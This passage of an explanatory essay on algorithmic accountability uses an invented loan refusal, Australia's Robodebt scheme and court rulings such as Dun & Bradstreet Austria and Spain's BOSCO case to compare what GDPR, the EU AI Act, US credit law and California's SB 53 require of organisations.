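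### Many hands and three other barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability, and identified four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she co-wrote, applies the same barriers to machine learning.

The best known is the *problem of many hands*. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to tell who should answer for it. In the loan case, the copied record, the lower cut-off and the caseworker's inaction were each necessary for the refusal. The record company, the lender and the caseworker can therefore each truthfully say that the applicant would have got the loan if someone else had acted differently. Machine learning involves even more people. Cooper and colleagues point out that developers often build on models another company has trained, which are themselves the work of many people.

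Knowing what caused an accident may not be enough to decide who is accountable for it. Poechhacker and Kacianka discuss a fatal crash in Arizona involving one of Uber's self-driving test cars. The software failed to recognise a pedestrian crossing the road, the safety driver was distracted, and the manufacturer's emergency braking system was switched off because it interfered with the self-driving system. Poechhacker and Kacianka draw three diagrams of who or what could have changed the car's path. The driver can be accountable if she could have taken over, but not in the diagram where no human could affect what happened. People have to agree on a diagram before they can use it to assign accountability. They also have to agree on what each party should have done, because a diagram of causes doesn't show that.

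Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with many hands:

- It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, without working out who did what.
- It can start with the person at the top, who then deals with subordinates internally.
- It can pick any member and hold that person responsible for everything, which is quick but usually unfair.
- It can judge each person on their own contribution, which Bovens considers morally the most adequate during the judgement stage.

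The lender's regulator would probably treat the lender as a single body. Judging people individually would be fairer to the caseworker, but it depends on records of who approved the cut-off and who saw the file. All four approaches are also designed for people within one organisation, and the people in the loan case work for three. Cooper and colleagues suggest *strict liability* for some such harms, under which whoever is best placed to prevent the harm pays for it even if nobody proves fault. For the copied record, that would be the company that matched the files. This compensates the applicant and gives the company a reason to be careful, but it doesn't require an explanation.

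Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating *bugs* as inevitable. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because every statistical model makes some mistakes. If the loan formula's 0.70 is accurate, 30 per cent of applicants with that score would have repaid. The lender could tell the applicant that she was one of this expected minority. But she was refused because of a false record, which somebody could have corrected. Even the statistical mistakes depend on where the lender sets its cut-off.

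People can also use the *computer as a scapegoat*, as when a caseworker says that "the system" refused the loan. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues add that companies may blame the human user instead, citing Tesla and crashes involving Autopilot. The lender could likewise blame its caseworker, although it gave her hundreds of files a day and little reason to open them.

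The remaining barrier is *ownership without liability*, where the developer keeps the profits from a system even when the applicant is harmed by its errors. A developer may claim its formula as a trade secret, refuse to let auditors examine it, and disclaim responsibility for the results in its contract.

Cooper and colleagues do not think these barriers are permanent. Many researchers chose to treat unfair outcomes as faults that developers should correct, rather than dismiss them as an unavoidable property of machine learning.

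### Whether accountability needs transparency

NIST states that "accountability presupposes transparency". In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) challenge the idea that accountability requires an organisation to publish its program code. They also point out that, even after publication, people may still wonder whether the organisation used the published rule in their own case. If the lender published its formula and a cut-off of 0.40, the applicant could not tell whether it had used 0.75 for the manager's cousin.

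Kroll and colleagues propose using cryptography to deal with this. The lender could do so in four steps:

1. *Commit to the rule.* The lender feeds its formula, its cut-off and a long random number into a standard program that turns them into a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the rule. If the lender later changes the rule, the code will no longer match.
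2. *Commit to the data.* When someone applies, the lender produces a code for her data in the same way.
3. *Prove the result.* The lender issues its decision with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the rule behind the published code, applied to the data behind the applicant's code, gives "refused".
4. *Check the proof.* The applicant, or anyone helping her, runs a program that accepts or rejects the proof. If the lender had used a different cut-off for her, it would have no practical way to produce a proof that passed.

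Without the random number, someone who knew the formula could run all 101 cut-offs from 0.00 to 1.00 through the program and see which one produced the published code.

Tools like these can establish what Kroll and colleagues call *procedural regularity*, meaning that the lender used the same rule for everyone, fixed it before knowing who would apply, and made decisions that someone with the rule and the data could reproduce. If chance plays a part, the lender must also show that it did not control the result. For example, a lender that promises to have a person recheck a random tenth of its refusals could redraw the sample until it left out the embarrassing cases, unless the system limits it to a single draw.

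*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes how the same approach could work for courts. Judges, police and companies would publish cryptographic commitments to surveillance actions that must stay secret during an investigation. They would then prove that they followed the rules and publish total figures without revealing individual cases.

Such a proof would not have helped the refused applicant. It would confirm that M = 1 gives her a score of 0.70 and that 0.70 is above the cut-off. It would not show whose payment it was, because the lender committed to the false record along with the rest of her data. It also would not show whether the caseworker had read the file. The lender would have had to publish a new code when it lowered its cut-off, so people could have seen that something had changed, but not what or why.

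A consistent rule can still be unjust. A lender that refused everyone with a low income could prove that it had applied that rule consistently. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. They also describe techniques that can show that a rule ignores an attribute such as race, or meets a chosen standard of fairness, but somebody still has to choose and defend that standard.

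This argument refutes the claim that accountability requires full publication, but it doesn't refute most of NIST's claim. NIST defines transparency as the availability of information about a system, and a published code with a proof is information. In Bovens's scheme, too, the actor has to inform the forum before the forum can question it. That forum could be a regulator rather than the public. The regulator could read the lender's formula in confidence and ask why it penalises people on low incomes so harshly for a missed payment. Accountability therefore requires enough transparency for the forum to judge the conduct in question, though the public may need much less.

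### When a forum cannot or will not act

Access to information is not enough to make anyone answer for a decision because, as Bovens points out, an organisation can publish information without any particular forum examining it. Ananny and Crawford similarly object that seeing a system does not give people control over it.

A forum can exist and still fail to hold a lender to account. Suppose the lender sends complete and accurate records to three regulators. The first has skilled analysts who find the copied record, but it can only write a letter, which the lender ignores. The second can impose large fines but employs nobody who can read the logs. The third has both the powers and the staff, but its managers want good relations with lenders and never open the file. The applicant gets the same result from all three, although the lender has been equally transparent with each. More disclosure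 by the lender would not help, because the first regulator needs legal powers, the second needs trained staff and the third needs independence.

*Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* finds that accountability for SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, depended on political forums acting beforehand, because later correction was very difficult.

An organisation may also try to act as its own forum. Governments and companies increasingly write *algorithmic impact assessments*, which describe the harm a system might do and identify who is responsible for putting it right. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) calls these assessments promising but warns against relying on self-assessment and narrow technical measures. If the lender assessed itself, it might report that its formula predicted defaults accurately without consulting the people whose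 records were wrong.

Publishing information about an organisation can influence it even when no forum has formal powers over it. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports online, and Bovens found little evidence that many parents acted on them, but head teachers felt increasingly obliged to account for their schools in public. Publishing a lender's refusal rates in a public table might make it more careful for the same reason, if it cares what people think.

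### A nested scheme and its limits

In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) treat explainability and interpretability as synonyms and place them inside transparency. In their account, transparency contributes to *traceability* (being able to find where something came from) and *auditability* (being able to evaluate a system thoroughly), and all of these contribute to accountability. They acknowledge that others arrange the terms differently. The European Commission, for example, places traceability inside transparency.

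The scheme fits the loan case when everything goes well, because each step gives the applicant what she needs for the next. The refusal letter mentions a missed payment, so she asks for her file. The file leads her to the records company, whose logs show how it matched the entry. She takes the logs to a regulator, which orders a correction.

The steps don't always depend on each other, however. Accountability can rest on outcome figures, without explainability. A regulator could find that a lender refuses twice as many women as men with the same repayment record, and demand a justification, even if nobody can explain any single score. An explanation may also fail to add to transparency, especially when an interested party writes it and leaves out the missed payment. Beaudouin and colleagues accept that an organisation can be transparent by releasing raw information that few people understand,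 so even in their own terms transparency does not require explainability.

The last step is the weakest. Explanations, logs and audits give a forum evidence, but they do not create the forum or give it powers. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) similarly argues that individuals often want an explanation as a means to something else, such as challenging a decision, and that an explanation alone gives them too little support.

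Accountability can also promote transparency. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) argues that accountability makes the other ideas enforceable, because an organisation has little reason to be transparent if nobody can hold it to account for secrecy. The paper recommends deciding first who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, why and how, and then working out what information that requires. For the loan applicant, that information would include her file and its matching log. A lender that started with explainability might improve its letters but never keep that log.

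### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a simple rule may help little when accountability fails. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme, which involved no machine learning, to claim back welfare payments from people whose reported income did not match their tax records. Many benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. When someone did not supply payslips or other details, the scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights.

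Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 with no income. She correctly reports earning nothing while on benefits. The scheme would average her annual income of A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, wrongly treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, and claim that she owed money. People in her position then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

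According to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, the government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. It also showed that many bodies had a chance to stop the averaging.

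| Date | Body | What it did | Effect on the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the social services department | Advised that averaging did not fit the law | Officials went ahead, and the proposal to Cabinet stated that no new law was needed |
| 2017 | Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Decided in several individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt | The government did not appeal, the decisions stayed unpublished, and the scheme continued |
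| April 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Criticised how the scheme treated people | The report did not settle whether averaging was lawful |
| November 2019 | Federal Court | Declared one woman's debt invalid, with the government's agreement | The government had stopped relying on averaging alone about a week earlier |

The lawyers could only advise. The tribunal could overturn individual debts but not the whole scheme, and only those involved in a case saw the tribunal's reasons, so other people could not use them. The government could have appealed and obtained a public ruling that applied more widely, but it would have risked losing. The Ombudsman had public authority and access to information but did not resolve the central legal question.

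Robodebt is strong evidence that an interpretable rule does not make officials answer for it. It is weaker evidence about transparency, because the legal advice and the tribunal's decisions were hidden from the public. If people had seen them in 2017, the scheme might have ended sooner. But critics had already publicly explained the flaw in the averaging by then. Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, argues that discussions of algorithmic accountability focus too much on opacity, and Robodebt supports that view.

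The case also shows how liability differs from accountability. In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$112 million on top of refunds, without admitting liability. People received money, but ministers and officials did not have to explain their conduct in public until the Royal Commission. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. A further settlement in 2025, nearly eleven years after the lawyers' first warning, added A$475 million in compensation.

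### Whether audits lead to change

Auditors can provide the questioning that Robodebt lacked for so long, but someone has to act on their findings. The evidence on how often anyone does is mixed.

The clearest success of auditing involved programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 the audit *Gender Shades* reported that products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the products again in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group.

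The comparison suggests that public naming helped, but five companies are too few to rule out that they would have improved anyway. The auditors' measure was also easy to repeat, and the companies could fix the problem without giving up a profitable use of the product. A lender asked to raise its cut-off would have more to lose.

Legal requirements have produced less accountability than lawmakers may have hoped. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an annual bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so when an audit is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. The city agency to which employers must answer under the law has also missed possible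 violations. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, according to a December 2025 report.

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed a wide range of audits and concluded that only some lead to accountability. Government audits can do better when elected politicians are watching. Rotterdam's court of audit had no power to switch off the city's welfare-fraud model, yet the city accepted the court's recommendations. Accepting recommendations doesn't guarantee that they will be carried out, however, and researchers rarely compare audited organisations with similar unaudited ones. A regulator could check whether its own audits worked by returning to the lender a year later, drawing a new sample of refusals and counting how many were still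 based on another person's record.

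## What the law demands under each of these names

In the United States, the lender would have to tell the refused applicant its main reasons for refusing her. In the European Union, she could also ask for the data it held on her and an account of how it used them. Lawmakers call many such disclosure duties "transparency", including some that require telling people only that a machine was involved.

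The table lists the main rules and matches each one to the closest of the four terms in their working senses.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | What | When | Closest term | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) (EU) | The organisation in charge of the data tells the person they concern | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Normally within a month of a request | Explainability | In force |
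| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | The provider of a high-risk system tells the organisation that uses it | Instructions, limits and known risks | With the system | Transparency, with some interpretability | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50 (EU) | Providers and users of certain systems tell the people who encounter them | That they are dealing with AI or its products | At the first interaction or exposure | Transparency | In force |
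| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The organisation that used a high-risk system tells the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request | Explainability, with some transparency | Unclear until December 2027 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | The lender tells the applicant | The principal reasons for refusal | Within 30 days of a completed application, or later on request if the notice only offers reasons | Explainability | In force |
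| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Whoever acts on a credit report tells the person it concerns | Which company supplied the report, and how to see and dispute it | With notice of the refusal | Transparency, with some accountability | In force |
| Transparency law 19/2013 (Spain) | Public bodies tell anyone who asks | Information they hold, which can include program code | Normally within a month | Transparency | In force |
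| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the largest AI models tell the public and the state | Safety policies, model reports and serious incidents | Mostly by the time they release a model | Transparency, with some accountability | In force |

### The GDPR and a phone contract in Vienna

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them and any available information about where the data came from. If the organisation makes important decisions about them solely by automated means, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether those words create a right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that they do.

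The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract worth €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that showed her credit standing to be very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

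The company lost in 2019, but CK received no new information. The city of Vienna still declined to enforce the decision, and she challenged its refusal in court. The court appointed an expert, who thought she should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

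The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required everything on the expert's list. The judges held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, but they did not adopt the list. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from giving that explanation.

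The GDPR gives people the right to contest automated decisions, and the Court reasoned that they can't do so effectively unless they understand the reasons for them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own, because CK could have received either and still not understood the decision. The Court suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how much different data would have changed the result.

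If the invented lender sent the refused applicant only "0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10M + 0.30LM", she would have a complete description of the model but wouldn't know that M referred to her payment record. Publishing the formula would increase transparency without explaining her score. The formula is simple, though, so a sentence or two about what the letters mean might be enough.

The GDPR uses "transparent" in another sense. Article 12 requires organisations to give people information in a "transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", so the word describes how clearly an organisation writes to people. A letter can be transparent in this sense without mentioning the lender's cut-off or caseworkers.

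The Court also distinguished explaining the logic from checking the data. People can check their data through the general right to see them, which doesn't depend on the right to an explanation. The loan applicant would need that general right more than an explanation, because a copy of her file would show the missed payment and, if the lender had recorded it, which company supplied the entry. She could then demand a correction.

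### Trade secrets and token reviewers

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that calls its method a trade secret, as Dun & Bradstreet did, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done. The Court also ruled that member states cannot decide the outcome in advance, as Austria had done with a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

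The authority or court thus acts as a forum and can examine the formula in confidence, even if CK never sees it. This protects her only if its staff understand the formula or can appoint an expert who does.

The right to an explanation covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender might argue that its caseworker's involvement exempts it from the duty. That probably wouldn't work for the invented lender. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives the score draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a caseworker who almost never departs from the score doesn't make the decision a human one, though a caseworker who read every file and often disagreed with the score might.

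The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. As of 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the package still had to go through the EU's legislative process.

### What a provider must tell the lender

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" uses. Annex III lists many of these, including credit scoring. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, from the *deployer*, which uses it. If the lender bought its model from a vendor, the vendor would be the provider and the lender the deployer.

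*Article 13*, from the European Commission's online edition of the Act, ties transparency closely to interpretability. Providers must make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". An analyst who knows what a score of 0.70 means, and when to distrust it, may understand enough to comply, since the deployer doesn't have to be able to follow the model's calculations.

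The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight arrangements. Where relevant, the instructions must explain how to collect and read the system's logs. The provider has to report how the system performs for particular groups only "when appropriate", and describe its technical ability to help explain outputs only "where applicable".

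The vendor that delivered two million parameters and called the result transparent would have trouble complying with this article, because the lender must be able to understand the vendor's instructions. But the article gives the applicant no direct rights. Article 26 will separately require lenders to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

None of this applies to credit scoring yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

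Even then, systems already in use will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor could therefore put a scoring model on the market in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without ever having to write the instructions. A lender could argue that lowering the cut-off doesn't change the system's design, even though it changes who gets a loan.

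### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 requires much less information and has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out four main duties:

- Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it.
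- Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition or to systems that sort them into categories by their physical features.
- Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or an editor controls it.

Providers of generators that were already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

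If the applicant discussed her loan with the lender's chatbot, Article 50 would require that she be told it wasn't a person. The article would not require anyone to tell her about the scoring model, because the European Commission excludes systems that work only in the background. Even a required notice can contain very little information. A shop that used emotion recognition on its customers would have to tell them so, but would not have to explain why.

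### The right in Article 86

Article 86 comes closer to what the applicant wants. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers almost every use in Annex III, but it applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

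Article 86 can apply to a decision based on the system's output even if the decision isn't fully automated, so a lender whose caseworkers genuinely reviewed each score could still owe an explanation. It applies only where no other EU law already provides a right to an explanation, so an applicant refused on the score alone would normally rely on the GDPR, while one refused by a caseworker who had considered the score would rely on Article 86.

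The emphasis on procedure suggests that the lender would have to describe more than its formula. To explain the model's role, it would presumably have to mention the cut-off and the caseworker's power to override. It is less clear how much the lender would have to reveal about the model itself. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by BEUC, the European consumer federation that campaigned for the right, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That reading is plausible, but the Act's article doesn't specify such a test. Commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that the right entered the Act with little discussion of its implications.

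It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone it. But the rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers to the Annex III list, which already includes credit scoring. A lender could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet, and that its own system will be exempt after December 2027 unless its design changes. Both arguments seem reasonable, so applicants would be safer relying on the GDPR where they can.

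In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) examined the proposed Act before lawmakers added this right. They argue that research on explainable AI tends to treat transparency as an end in itself and concentrates on explaining algorithms, while in the Act transparency is a means to wider aims such as accountability and human rights. They warn that developers who rely only on this research will leave many of the Act's concerns unaddressed. Article 13 supports their argument, because an explanation method could not produce most of the instructions the article requires, such as those on oversight and foreseeable misuse.

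Their proposals include clarifying the legal status of explanation methods and developing ways to explain datasets as well as models. The legal status of these methods remains a practical problem because neither Article 13 nor Article 86 names a method or sets a standard of faithfulness, so a lender cannot tell from the text whether a SHAP chart would satisfy either article.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

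US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require them to state the specific principal reasons, so telling an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her, and that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. For example, a lender can cite "length of residence" without saying that she had moved too recently.

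But the lender must give its real reasons. CDIA, the trade association for credit reporting companies, quotes the commentary's requirement to "disclose the actual reasons for denial" even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. If a model penalised people for the age of their car, the lender would have to say so.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender cannot use a model so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that lenders could rely on the checklist of common reasons on the regulator's sample forms only if the reasons they ticked were specific and reflected what had actually led to the refusal.

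The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents it withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, which contain no exception for complex models. Lenders must still give specific reasons, but they no longer have the CFPB's guidance on how it would apply that duty to a neural network.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would probably help the applicant more. It requires a lender that refuses someone even partly because of a credit report to name the company that supplied it, and to tell the person that they can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. The same duty applies to employers, landlords and insurers that use such reports.

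This law covers where the data came from and gives her a way to challenge it, but the CFPB also withdrew some of the guidance on it on the same day. The withdrawn documents covered matching records by name alone, what people should see when they request their files, and how companies should investigate disputes. All three concern problems like the copied missed payment.

### Whether an attribution would satisfy the law

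Suppose the lender calculates a feature attribution using the first baseline, someone with neither problem, and finds that income contributes 0.35 and the missed payment 0.25. Whether sending this result to the applicant fulfills the lender's legal duty depends on which law applies.

In the United States, the lender would not have to send the numbers. It could use them to identify two principal reasons and write "low income" and "missed payment on your credit record". That would probably be enough, because there are only two reasons and both features led to the refusal.

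A lender using a neural network would have more difficulty. It would have to know that its attribution method had identified the actual reasons for its decision, and attribution methods can disagree about which features rank highest. A footnote in the 2022 circular warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The warning no longer has official standing, but lenders would still face this problem.

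The choice of baseline matters here too. The commentary on Regulation B lets a lender select reasons from a credit score by comparing the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. These methods suit scorecards that add up points for each factor, so they don't quite fit a formula that adds an extra 0.30 for a combination of factors. Shapley values are one way to adapt them, and the two baselines then produce different notices.

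| Comparison | Income | Missed payment | Reasons in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The riskiest group that the lender accepts (low income, no missed payment) | 0 | 0.40 | Missed payment |
| All applicants, if the four groups are the same size | 0.2125 | 0.1625 | Low income, then missed payment |

With the first comparison, the applicant would learn of the false record immediately. With the second, she would see it listed after her income, which she might take to be the main problem. Comparing her with people on higher incomes who also have a missed payment would hide the record, but this would be harder to defend, because it is neither of the accepted comparisons and the lender may not leave out a principal reason.

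The attribution alone would probably not satisfy the GDPR. The applicant could work out which data the lender had used, but "0.35" and "0.25" would mean little to someone who has never heard of a baseline. She also couldn't learn from them how different data would have changed the result, which is the one kind of information the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested might be enough.

A short letter would be much more likely to meet the legal requirement: "We used your income and your payment record. With no missed payment, you would have scored 0.30 and we would have granted the loan." If the lender used a neural network, an explanation taken from a simpler model that imitates it might not be enough, because the lender has to explain the procedure "actually applied".

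It is less clear whether the lender would have to disclose its cut-off. The Court's example of a result is a credit profile, which suggests that explaining the score of 0.70 might be enough. But the applicant has the right to contest the decision, and she can hardly do that without knowing why her score led to a refusal. Requiring disclosure fits the Court's reasoning better, especially when the same lender produces the score and applies the cut-off.

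Neither explanation would tell her whose payment it was. She would have to find that out from her credit report in the United States or from a copy of her data in Europe.

### BOSCO's source code

Spain's Supreme Court considered a different request, for the entire source code of a program called BOSCO. The program checks who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable customers. It is rule-based software, with conditions that people wrote to match the regulations, and it learns nothing from data. The campaign group Civio asked for the code because it believed BOSCO was refusing people who were entitled to the discount. The government declined, partly on intellectual property grounds. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), written before the ruling, dismisses that argument as an excuse.

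Lower courts had sided with the government, but on 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Civio's appeal and ruled that it should have the code. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025) treats access to public information as a constitutional right that individuals can enforce against the administration. Spanish law allows exceptions, including for intellectual property and public security, but the court had to weigh them against the reasons for disclosure.

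This is compatible with the European ruling that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, because the two courts were dealing with different needs. CK wanted to understand one decision about herself, while Civio wanted to check a whole program against the law. Suppose a regulation grants a discount to households with incomes of up to €15,000, and a programmer writes "less than 15,000" by mistake. A household with exactly €15,000 might be told that its income was too high, which would be a clear and faithful explanation of what the program did. Someone who compared the code with the regulation would see that the program was wrong for every such household.

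BOSCO's code is unusually informative because it contains the rules. The code of a machine learning system may contain only instructions for multiplying inputs by numbers stored in a separate file. Anyone checking such a system would also need those numbers, and probably the training data. The Spanish ruling therefore doesn't establish that source code alone would be enough to scrutinize a trained model.

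Software this simple can also fall outside laws on AI. The AI Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so BOSCO probably falls outside the Act, and Article 86 would not help someone it refused. A general transparency law can cover BOSCO because it applies to information held by public bodies, whatever technology they use. Such a law would not cover a private lender's formula.

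### Transparency about the most powerful models

Some newer laws use "transparency" for disclosures by the companies that develop large general-purpose models. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act are rules of this kind. According to the European Commission, they cover documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on a model, and a summary of the training content, while Article 50 covers what people are told when they encounter AI or its output.

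California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Any developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The larger developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

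The law also creates some accountability. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who raise certain safety concerns. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the larger companies.

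None of these duties requires a developer to make its model interpretable or to explain any single output. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so a wrongly refused loan is outside its scope. If the lender replaced its formula with a frontier model, the developer could comply with SB 53 without knowing anything about the applicant, and she would still have to get the reasons for the refusal from the lender, under the credit laws.
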